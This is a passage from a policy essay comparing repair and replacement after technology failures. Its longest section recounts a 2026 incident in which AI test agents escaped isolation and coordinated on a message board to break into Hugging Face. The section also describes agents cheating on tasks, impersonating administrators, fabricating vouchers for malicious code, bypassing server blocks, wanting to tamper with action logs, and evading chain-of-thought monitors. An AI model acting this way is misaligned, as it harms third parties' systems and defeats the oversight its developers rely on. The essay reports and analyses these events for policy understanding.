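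Waymo's safety record helps explain why regulators let it grow. In a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025, Waymo's own researchers estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. These figures depend on an estimate of how many human crashes go unreported, but a study of insurance claims with the insurer Swiss Re also found large reductions. Hubbard reports 6.0 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest rate in seven quarters. That figure includes even the slightest contact, so it cannot be compared with ordinary crash statistics for human drivers.

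Waymo has also had faults. In December 2025 it recalled its software after cars had driven past stopped school buses, and in 2026 it kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. Both were limited fixes that left the cars driverless. Waymo's finances are less settled than its safety record. Alphabet's division for newer businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger.

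### Uber's exit after the Tempe crash

An earlier accident had a similar outcome. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never predicted her path correctly. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency maneuvers, to avoid braking for false alarms.

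This car had a safety driver, who was watching a television program on her phone. The board found that her inattention was the probable cause and criticized Uber's safety culture and poor supervision of drivers. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and the company closed its program there. Uber resumed limited tests in Pittsburgh that December. In 2020, it agreed to transfer its self-driving unit to Aurora, a rival developer, and invest $400 million in Aurora.

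Waymo opened a commercial service in the Phoenix suburbs, including Tempe, nine months after the crash. Uber is now one of its distributors. EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026) notes that Uber's app is the only way to book a Waymo car in Austin and Atlanta.

### Whether driver assistance gained

The obvious alternative to a driverless car is driver assistance, in which software steers and brakes but a person remains responsible. It benefited somewhat from Cruise's closure, because GM moved engineers and technology from Cruise to its own system, Super Cruise. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped roads but uses a camera to check that they are watching.

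But driver assistance did not replace robotaxis, because passengers would still need someone to drive. A former Cruise customer could call a Waymo or a taxi with a human driver. The Tempe crash also weakened the argument that human supervision makes automation safe, since people find it hard to stay alert while software does nearly all the driving. In December 2023, two months after the San Francisco accident, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive.

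Despite both accidents, the companies that sell driver assistance have since moved toward greater autonomy instead of deciding to keep a human in charge permanently. Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat, and GM plans to sell a car in 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road.

### Why driverless cars may be a poor guide to agents

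A robotaxi has one task, and its developer can test it on millions of examples. The same general-purpose agent might edit payment software and negotiate with a supplier. Cruise's engineers failed to anticipate one unusual collision on a city street, and an agent's developer has to anticipate a far wider range of situations.

Governments also license robotaxis by location. The DMV could take Cruise off California's roads with one order while Waymo continued, and officials could let Waymo expand a few counties at a time. No agency issues comparable permits for most work by AI agents. After a serious failure, a government might therefore find it harder to remove one supplier, and might instead do very little or impose rules on every supplier.

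Robotaxis can also be compared with human drivers. About 1.2 people die in traffic per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Cruise had driven about 5 million miles when the accident happened. Human drivers would be expected to cause 0.06 deaths over that distance, so Cruise's record was too short to show whether its cars caused fewer. Waymo has now passed 300 million miles (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*), over which human drivers would be expected to cause 3.6 deaths. City driving differs from the national average, but a comparison is possible. For general-purpose agents, nobody has a unit equivalent to the mile or a human failure rate for everything they do. After an accident, it would therefore be harder for developers to defend the design with statistics, and for critics to show that it was unusually dangerous.

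The most important difference may be the kind of fault. Cruise's car misjudged where a person was and followed a badly chosen rule. Bengio objects to agents because they may deceive people or resist control in pursuit of goals nobody gave them, and nothing in the engineering findings suggests that the car did either. The accident gave regulators good reason to distrust Cruise and demand better software, but little reason to think every driverless car shared a dangerous tendency.

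## The Hugging Face incident and the response to it in 2026

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 fit Bengio's warnings much better than Cruise's car did. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on something else, and about 700 of them joined an attack that nobody had asked for. By mid-October, companies and outside researchers had disclosed about a dozen more incidents, most of them smaller. Developers, customers and governments have had nearly five months to respond.

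### What the agents did

In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the test without many of its usual safeguards to learn what the models were capable of. Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and some of it from GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents found ways around both restrictions.

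Three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents started using an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR's president, Chris Painter, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, which would mean about one in eight joined the board. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the share may have been smaller.

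The trouble began when agents looked for ways to cheat on tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 problems, and some of these were impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The investigators found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's first account, OpenAI (2026), had described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They believed the scoring software would also check whether they had obtained the flag by the intended method. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

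The agents also divided the work. One sent out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others recruited agents that were running out of time and pressed them to try experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. Some refused, including one that wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and left.

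Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It disclosed the intrusion on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got a security alert on July 19 and connected it to the intrusion the next day. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not understand the board's significance.

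### Confirmed harm and possible harm

Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, recommends separating what the models did, what the systems around them permitted, and what Hugging Face has confirmed. The confirmed harm is modest. The agents got into a limited set of internal datasets, took several credentials, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials, and hire forensic specialists, but it found no tampering with the models and datasets its users download.

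The agents also used accounts on four other online services. Inside OpenAI, they caused an outage and gained administrator control of a research cluster, though the company reports no effect on customer data or products. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the 17,600 actions recorded in the attack failed. A Hugging Face employee told her that the agents had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

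The incident could have caused far more harm, because the agents had administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. An attacker with that access who wanted to do damage could have tried to corrupt software that many companies install. At the Senate hearing in September, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, spoke of agents that "crash a hospital ER" or shut down a bank, though no agent in these incidents did either.

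### The other incidents

Several developers checked their own records after OpenAI's disclosure. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has kept a running log of what they found.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 11–12 | OpenAI agents start leaving notes on a public wiki and, separately, on an internal OpenAI system |
| June 18 | An OpenAI agent enters nonpublic parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service |
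| July 9–13 | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three break-ins by its model Claude |
| August 5 | The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Meta each disclose incidents during testing |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the METR and Redwood investigators publish their reports |
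| Early September | Outside researchers report that OpenAI agents took over a German-language wiki |
| September 18 | Google confirms that its model Gemini broke into three companies in May |
| Early October | The Wikimedia Foundation reports edits and failed break-in attempts by OpenAI agents |
| October 9 | Anthropic describes more activity by its agents without naming the websites involved; the *New York Times*, citing two sources, reports that the agents submitted 20 incomplete US visa applications |

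These cases do not all support the same conclusion. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had attacked real organizations. Anthropic had told Claude that the test was a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. In the worst case, malicious code that Claude published ran on 15 real computers. A person given the same instructions might have made the same mistake, at least at first. The rate of one in 23,500 is also a poor measure of how often Claude would attack if it could, because most of the runs presumably had no internet access.

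The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two tests in late July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to vouch for the code, wrote to the project's maintainers and denied everything when somebody objected. The institute believes the attempt failed and did no harm, but is unsure how far the model recognized that it was dealing with real people.

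The German wiki case is closer to the Hugging Face attack. According to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), OpenAI's agents used the site to collaborate on tasks, and some of them posed as one of its administrators. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months without disclosing it. Google also kept quiet about Gemini's break-ins from July until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them in September. Google explained that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it detected it had reached a real company.

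In the Australian case, the agent was researching public spending on medicines when it bypassed repeated blocks and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, which makes the case more relevant to ordinary users than the cybersecurity tests are.

### Four explanations and their remedies

One explanation is that containment and monitoring failed. OpenAI's August report puts the agents' misbehavior first, including cheating and persistence on impossible tasks, but it also lists missing safeguards as a factor. The company had a system that reads a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes to itself as it works, but that system was not running on this test. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.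 It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. If agents acted independently, a hundredfold reduction would have left about seven attackers instead of 700. If this explanation is right, the remedy is to extend the safeguards that customers already have to internal tests, and to isolate those tests better.

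These estimates are encouraging, but OpenAI made them after using its knowledge of this attack to improve its monitoring. A monitor is likely to do better against an attack its designers have studied than against a new one.

Hawley and several state officials blamed corporate negligence. In August, Alabama's attorney general accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight". The missed warning from May supports the charge, as does the fact that the agents worked for days before anyone at OpenAI stopped them. The Los Angeles Times (2026) quoted an expert who called the companies' security practices "insufficient" and wanted independent organizations to test their models. On this view, the main remedy is to make companies that test or sell agents carelessly liable for the damage.

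Bengio traced the behavior to the way developers train agents. In his September 11 essay, he argued that larger models trained for longer get better at finding whatever earns a reward, and that agents with overlapping goals have a reason to communicate. He expects the incidents to become more severe unless developers "revisit the principles" on which they train their most advanced models.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from OpenAI's review of a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common as training went on, and that training had then reinforced it. Unauthorized messages between agents had also become more common. But an agent that sought only its own reward would not have sacrificed its task to help the others. OpenAI suspects that the habit of cooperating carried over from exercises that trained agents to work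 in teams. That would still be a fault in training, which OpenAI might be able to correct without giving up agents.

OpenAI now rewards models for recognizing that a task is broken and stopping safely, and it is building exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. Bengio wants a different training framework altogether. The two sides accept much of the same evidence but disagree about whether retraining will keep working as agents become more capable.

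The fourth explanation is that agents are an untrustworthy product. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a recall on October 10. A recall need not lead to a different design, since Cruise and Tesla both carried out recalls by updating their software. The computer scientist Cal Newport came closer to calling for a replacement. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, he argues that agents driven by language models are a particularly bad way to build AI, because the models produce plausible plans that may violate norms any junior engineer would understand.

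Newport names three systems he considers more reliable: Tesla's self-driving software, the protein-folding model AlphaFold, and Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. AlphaFold is not an agent, but the other two choose actions in pursuit of a goal, so his argument is really against letting language models make the plans. Neither AlphaFold nor Cicero could do a job such as fixing an online shop's payment program. One of his readers replied that companies use language models because they are good at writing code and carrying out plans, and that Google and Elon Musk's companies already own the alternatives.

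### The objection to "rogue"

Hawley's hearing was about "rogue AI", and most news coverage also used the word "rogue". Techdirt calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. An expert quoted by Scimex (2026) said that institutions must not use "the AI went rogue" to avoid responsibility. Newport compares a company that deploys these agents to someone who straps a weed trimmer to a dog, and argues that nobody would say the dog had gone rogue if it jumped the fence and damaged the neighbors' cars.

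Calling an agent "rogue" puts most of the blame on the agent rather than its developer, which weakens the case for negligence. It also suggests that one agent departed from normal behavior, whereas Bengio thinks this kind of training normally produces such behavior. He writes that agents "seek" and "try", but says this is shorthand for a mechanism and does not excuse their developers. PBS reports a milder meaning, in which an agent goes rogue when it takes actions that its instructions did not explicitly outline. By that definition, almost every useful agent goes rogue, since people use agents to avoid spelling out each step.

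### What the companies did

OpenAI shut down the research model and restricted access to it. According to Axios, the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning on August 18. It kept its largest planned training run on hold after that. It also built more isolated test environments and required chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. After the most serious alerts, staff are now expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong.

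These controls did not prevent another escape. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Since then, OpenAI has trained its frontier models with no live internet connection, and it can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. In October, METR reported that METR and Redwood researchers had tested OpenAI's monitoring over three weeks and still found several ways an agent could avoid it.

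In September, alarmed researchers called for a slowdown, and AI companies began to endorse a slower pace under the slogan "pacing the frontier". On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it may not have been a response to the Hugging Face attack. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

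Both companies also gave outside organizations internal access. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, under which it can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had urged the Senate in September to make embedded evaluations mandatory. The companies have now adopted a voluntary version that they can end, and it may make a law seem less urgent.

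### What governments did

Members of Congress reacted quickly, but their proposals have not yet become law. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to testify.

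State officials could act without Congress. Fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records. Their letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) recounts how an agent escaped its test environment and spent days attacking Hugging Face. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena. The Jerusalem Post reports that Alabama is investigating possible violations of its consumer protection law, and that OpenAI was asked to stop testing until it could control its agents.

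Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on an earlier AI bill. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced models for dangers including loss of control.

Hawley also led a Senate inquiry into the attacks and held a hearing on September 30, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley wanted companies to pay for damage caused by reckless design, Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards, and most of the other Republicans worried about falling behind China. Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) reports that Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, doubted the concern about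 China and asked why the Chinese government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents operate freely.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that negligence and product-liability law might already apply, along with the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Hacking laws are harder to use because they often require proof of intent, a requirement lawmakers wrote with human offenders in mind. He recommended strict liability, which would make a developer pay for certain kinds of harm even if nobody could prove carelessness.

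The White House preferred voluntary commitments. An order President Trump signed in June, before the attack, did not require companies to share information about their latest models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). On September 29, the day before the hearing, six companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Trump called "morally binding" (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Trump also signed an executive order that day making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred name for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

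Two liability bills followed. One, from Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, would make developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The other, the CLAIM Act from Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

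| Measure | Legal force | Effect on agents |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Does not compel companies to share information about their models | None on their design |
| House "kill switch" bill | Proposed | Would let the government shut down or restrict a risky model |
| Alabama subpoena | Binding on OpenAI | Requires answers, not changes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed | Would create a federal testing program |
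| September 29 accord | Voluntary | Promises internal controls and audits |
| September 29 executive order | Binding on federal agencies | Changes the name the government uses |
| LASST lawsuit | Pending | Would bar OpenAI's agents from entering others' systems without permission |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Proposed | Would make careless design or use more expensive |
| CLAIM Act | Proposed | Would make lawsuits easier |

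Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in California on September 29. It is seeking a court order, not money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If LASST wins, OpenAI could still build and sell agents, but another break-in could put it in contempt of court.

Each bill will lapse unless it passes before a new Congress convenes in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to start again.

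### Whether agents lost customers

There is little sign that companies retreated from agents after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, four months after the attack, and promoted its ability to work in teams of dozens of agents. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. That estimate covers growth up to about the time of the attack, so it cannot show whether customers held back afterward.

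AI stocks did fall sharply in November. Reuters attributed the worst day to doubts about financing and about returns on AI spending, and to fears that the Democrats' election victory would slow data center construction. If investors had been worried about agents attacking other companies, the fall should have come in July or August, when the disclosures were new.

The clearest restriction on supply came from Anthropic, which announced on November 30 that it would not release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. The decision is costly for the company, but it addresses misuse by people, and Anthropic continues to sell its existing agents.

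Hugging Face came out of the attack relying more on AI, and it did not ask for fewer agents. It had detected the intrusion partly with a language model, and it used AI agents to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The first models it tried, from Anthropic, refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it switched to an open Chinese model. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in OpenAI's announcement that safety required "broad access to AI for every defender". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

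### A patch so far

As of early December 2026, developers have patched their agents rather than replaced them with safer designs. No major developer has left the market, and those whose pauses have ended have resumed training the same kind of system with more supervision. OpenAI retired a research model, but it was one of many and had no customers.

Almost every measure contains agents without making them less agentic. Monitoring, isolation and faster shutdowns limit the damage an agent can do while it pursues a goal, and liability would make developers more careful about all three. OpenAI's decision to cut the live internet connection goes further because it removes a tool, which reduces agency as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses the term. But the decision applies to training, not to the agents that customers use. The House bill is the only proposal that could take a deployed agent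 away from its users, and it would do so one model at a time.

No senator or witness quoted by Roll Call or Liu suggested giving the agents' work to a non-agentic system. The witnesses, who included some of the people most worried about losing control of AI, asked for independent evaluations, readable reasoning and clearer liability. None of the bills would favor a different design, and there is no sign that a large customer has asked for one. Canada and Germany have helped fund LawZero as research rather than as a replacement for agents already in use.

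### Whether the harm was too small to matter

Someone could object that this was not a fair test, because nobody was hurt, Hugging Face stayed in business, and Google thought its own incidents too minor to announce. Newport suspects that the companies benefit from frightening stories about how powerful their models are. The disclosures also quickly became familiar. In August, Willison introduced Meta's incident with "Stop me if you've heard this one before", and in September he joked that Gemini had finally caught up on "Felony Bench".

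The objection is right that the damage was limited, but this does not fully explain the response. Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes events that only reveal a possible future harm, and this one clearly did. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". The accident at Three Mile Island had negligible effects on health, yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) imposed about 180 requirements on operating plants. The NRC already had authority over every reactor in the country, whereas no agency has comparable authority over AI agents. The White House also opposed new rules. A more harmful attack might have changed its position, but creating a regulator would still have taken time.

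The attack also gave critics of agents unusually good evidence. Investigators usually have to infer why a machine caused an accident, but here they could read more than a thousand transcripts in which agents discussed cheating and sometimes acknowledged that they had no permission. Future investigators may not have such clear records. At least 20% of the agents in the METR and Redwood sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and Hobbhahn told the Senate that researchers had already seen a model reason in ways people could not fully understand. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log such incidents and investigate the causes of the worst ones. Those investigations will be much harder if the reasoning becomes unreadable.

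In 2026, strong evidence of unwanted goal-seeking, without much damage, was not enough to make anyone replace agents. This is much weaker evidence of what people would do after a disaster. But if one happens soon, officials will already have drafts of liability and shutdown laws, and developers will have monitoring and outside assessment that they can expand. Nobody has prepared a comparable plan for moving customers to a non-agentic system.

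## What decided between repair and replacement across the cases

Double-hulled tankers and CFC substitutes replaced the designs that had failed. In the other four cases the incumbent design survived, although the robotaxi company Cruise did not.

| Case | What failed | Main causal story | Cheap patch? | Substitute ready? | Who would have made it | Legal deadline? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
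| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A valve, then the operators' response | Poor training and weak regulation | Yes | Heavy-water reactors in Canada; other designs needed years of work | Mostly foreign firms and laboratories | No | Patch, with a retreat from new orders |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Software that relied on one sensor | Bad software and lax certification | Yes | Airbus's A320neo, with a waiting list of years | Airbus, or Boeing with a new aircraft | For cockpit alerts, but Congress lifted it | Patch |
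| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Navigation, then a single hull | An inattentive crew and lax oversight | Yes | Yes | The same shipyards | Yes | Design replacement |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | CFCs in normal use | The chemicals themselves | For some uses | For spray cans; a promise for refrigeration | DuPont, its rivals and some of their customers | Yes, by treaty | Design replacement |
| Cruise, 2023 | Collision software, then disclosure | A company that regulators could not trust | Yes | Waymo, with the same kind of design | Waymo | No | Supplier exit |
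| Hugging Face, 2026 | Containment of AI agents | Poor safeguards and careless companies | Yes | No | LawZero, a nonprofit | No | Patch so far |

A patch is "cheap" if it costs little compared with replacing the design, so the repairs after Three Mile Island count as cheap even though they were expensive by any other standard. Several entries are judgment calls, especially the causes, which people disputed in every case.

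### Four explanations and the cases that fit them worst

The simplest explanation is that people replace a design when a substitute is ready. This fits tankers well, since double hulls had been in service for years, and AI agents, since nobody has finished building Scientist AI. It fits the ozone case worst, because governments agreed to cut CFC use while there was still no substitute for CFCs in car air conditioners. They relied partly on DuPont's promise to supply one. DuPont had the chemists and factories to keep that promise, whereas ASEA-Atom could not offer anything similar for its PIUS reactor.

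By the time of Three Mile Island, American utilities were buying almost no reactors of any type. They didn't buy Canada's heavy-water reactor either, despite its better operating record, which makes the case look like an exception of the opposite kind. The A320neo was also a finished product, but airlines couldn't get one in time to replace a grounded MAX.

Blame predicts replacement less well than Stone's work on causal stories might suggest, because a design can be replaced even when people mainly blame something else. CFCs do support the idea that people replace a design once they blame it, since the chemicals destroyed ozone even when everyone used them as intended. The Exxon Valdez fits that idea worst. Most accounts of the spill began with the captain and his crew, but Congress responded by requiring double hulls. A second hull can limit a spill whatever caused the ship to run aground,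 so its supporters only had to show that it would reduce the harm, which is much easier than showing that single hulls caused the accident.

Blaming the design may not be enough to get it replaced, either. The Soviet RBMK reactor stayed in use long after Chernobyl. Blame can even hinder reform, because it can make the people in charge of it defensive, as Nohrstedt (2022) points out in *The transformative potential of disasters*.

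Whether a cheap patch was available explains more of the cases. Boeing's new software and OpenAI's new monitoring both gave officials a reason to stop looking for alternatives. The American ban on most CFC spray cans had the same effect for several years. The Exxon Valdez is again the worst fit, because inspections and liability rules seem to have reduced spills first, yet owners still replaced their ships.

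Timing probably explains why the tanker case ended in replacement. Congress required double hulls in the same law that set the liability rules, so nobody could cite the rules' success as an argument against the hulls. If Congress had passed only the liability rules in 1988, shipowners might have pointed to years with few spills and asked why they needed new ships. Speed matters as much as price, since Boeing could repair the MAX years before it could have delivered a new aircraft.

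The remaining explanation is that replacement happens when incumbents can make and sell the substitute themselves. This fits DuPont and the shipyards, since both could profit from the change. It fits the 737 MAX worst, because Boeing knew how to design a new airliner but repaired the MAX, for which it had thousands of orders. A company that can make a substitute will still prefer a repair if the repair earns more.

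Incumbents can also have different interests from one another. Shipyards stood to gain from double hulls, but the shipowners who had to pay for them did not want them. DuPont supported the ozone treaty but then lost solvent customers to other methods. Replacement is faster and less contentious when incumbents can profit from it, but the tanker case suggests that it can go ahead even when the people who pay for it object.

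### What both replacements had

In both cases of replacement, a law or treaty made competitors switch by the same dates. None of the other cases had such a deadline that lasted.

Deadlines were partly a result of the other conditions, so they were less decisive than they appear. Legislators are more willing to set a deadline when they think an industry can meet it. Congress could require double hulls because ships with double hulls already existed, and it relaxed its requirement for modern cockpit alerts because airlines had ordered the 737-10 and no replacement was available. A deadline is not always needed, since most American makers of spray cans switched to cheaper alternatives before the federal ban.

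Two conditions therefore look necessary. Someone must be able to supply a substitute that does the same job, either now or by a believable date. Customers must also have a reason to switch that doesn't depend on their goodwill, such as a legal deadline or a lower price. Blame on the design, the lack of a cheap patch and incumbents who can profit from the change all look helpful, but each of the first two was missing in at least one of the two replacements. Non-agentic AI does not yet meet either of the necessary conditions.

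Two replacements are weak evidence that a legal deadline was necessary for replacement. Suppose a trait has nothing to do with the outcome and appears at random in two of the six cases. There are 15 possible pairs, so the trait has a 1 in 15 chance of matching the two replacements exactly. If each of the table's five columns of possible explanations held an unrelated trait of this kind, the chance of at least one exact match would be 1 − (14/15)⁵, or about 29%. The legal deadline is the only column that matches exactly, and that match may be luck.

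The six cases are also not a random sample, since they were chosen for their contrasting outcomes and most are famous. Failures that end in a quiet repair seldom become case studies. Few people outside the nuclear industry remember the earlier valve failure at Davis-Besse, for example. Repairs are therefore probably more common than the table suggests. Customers may also have abandoned some designs without a disaster that historians would notice.

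Outcomes can also take decades to settle. In 1984, the campaign against CFCs would have looked like a case of repair rather than replacement. The Hugging Face attack is less than five months old, so it may be too early to judge its outcome.

### How often disasters change policy

Larger samples give a better idea of what usually happens. *Policy Shock*, by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, describes how industrialized democracies respond to major crises, from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to new incentives, more transparency, reorganized agencies and tighter standards. Of these, tighter standards are the most direct way to force a change of design.

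Political scientists at Uppsala University looked for a general link between disasters and reform in 85 countries that had joined a United Nations agreement on preparing for natural hazards (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, 2021). Governments rated their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning. The researchers calculated how much each country's average rating rose between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015, and compared the change with the country's disasters in the earlier period. They counted events, deaths, people affected and economic losses relative to what was normal for that country.

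About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with more or worse disasters did not improve more. The relationship between disasters and progress was very weak and slightly negative. Swaziland reported the largest improvement, 1.55 points, after disasters that had affected fewer people than usual. Chile and Japan both suffered unusually heavy economic losses, but Chile improved by 0.85 points and Japan's rating did not change.

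Governments rated themselves, which is a weakness, although the ratings carried no reward or penalty. A more important limitation is that the study covered only policy on natural hazards. Japan's losses included those from the 2011 tsunami, which caused the Fukushima nuclear accident. Daniel Nohrstedt notes in Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021) that the accident led Japan to reduce its dependence on nuclear power. A disaster can transform one area of policy without affecting another, so the study probably understates how much disasters change policy.

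Cities show a similar pattern. *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) combined records of 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. Overall, the number and severity of disasters had a limited effect on how much cities adapted. Deaths had little effect. Economic losses led to more action against the same kind of disaster, but mainly in politically stable countries with merit-based public administration.

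Nohrstedt and colleagues found that 47% of the measures cities took addressed the kind of disaster that had recently struck, while 17% addressed a different kind. This resembles the instrumental learning that usually leads to patches. The percentages alone are weak evidence, because a city on a flood plain would plan for floods anyway. But the researchers also found that cities in regions with more disasters took fewer measures against other hazards, even after controlling for city size and several features of national government.

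These studies concern storms and earthquakes, which nobody can redesign, so they provide little evidence about the choice between two technologies. But they count against the idea that a bad enough disaster will produce reform by itself. Preparation may matter more than severity. Surminski and her co-authors studied New York City after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and concluded that the response to such an event may depend heavily on earlier planning and on the abilities of the organizations involved. Nohrstedt also describes a slower path, in which experience of several disasters builds up until governments act. International tanker rules developed partly in this way.

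### What accidents do to innovation

Research on medical devices is more relevant to design because it tracks what manufacturers do after something goes wrong. In October 2009, American regulators warned hospitals that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The scans used computed tomography (CT), which combines X-rays from many angles into detailed images. The hospital had set the scanner wrongly, but news coverage made doctors and patients more worried about CT in general.

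Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, used patents filed from 2005 to 2015 to see how manufacturers reacted to the scandal. They compared eight categories of radiation safety patents with 132 other categories for the same kind of equipment to estimate what would have happened without it. After 2010, each safety category had about 1.78 more patents a year than the estimated 1.63, an increase of roughly 110%. Most comparisons with other medical devices gave smaller increases, of 56% to 87%, and the strictest gave 36%. Applications to sell new radiation-based diagnostic devices also rose by about 30% relative to other devices.

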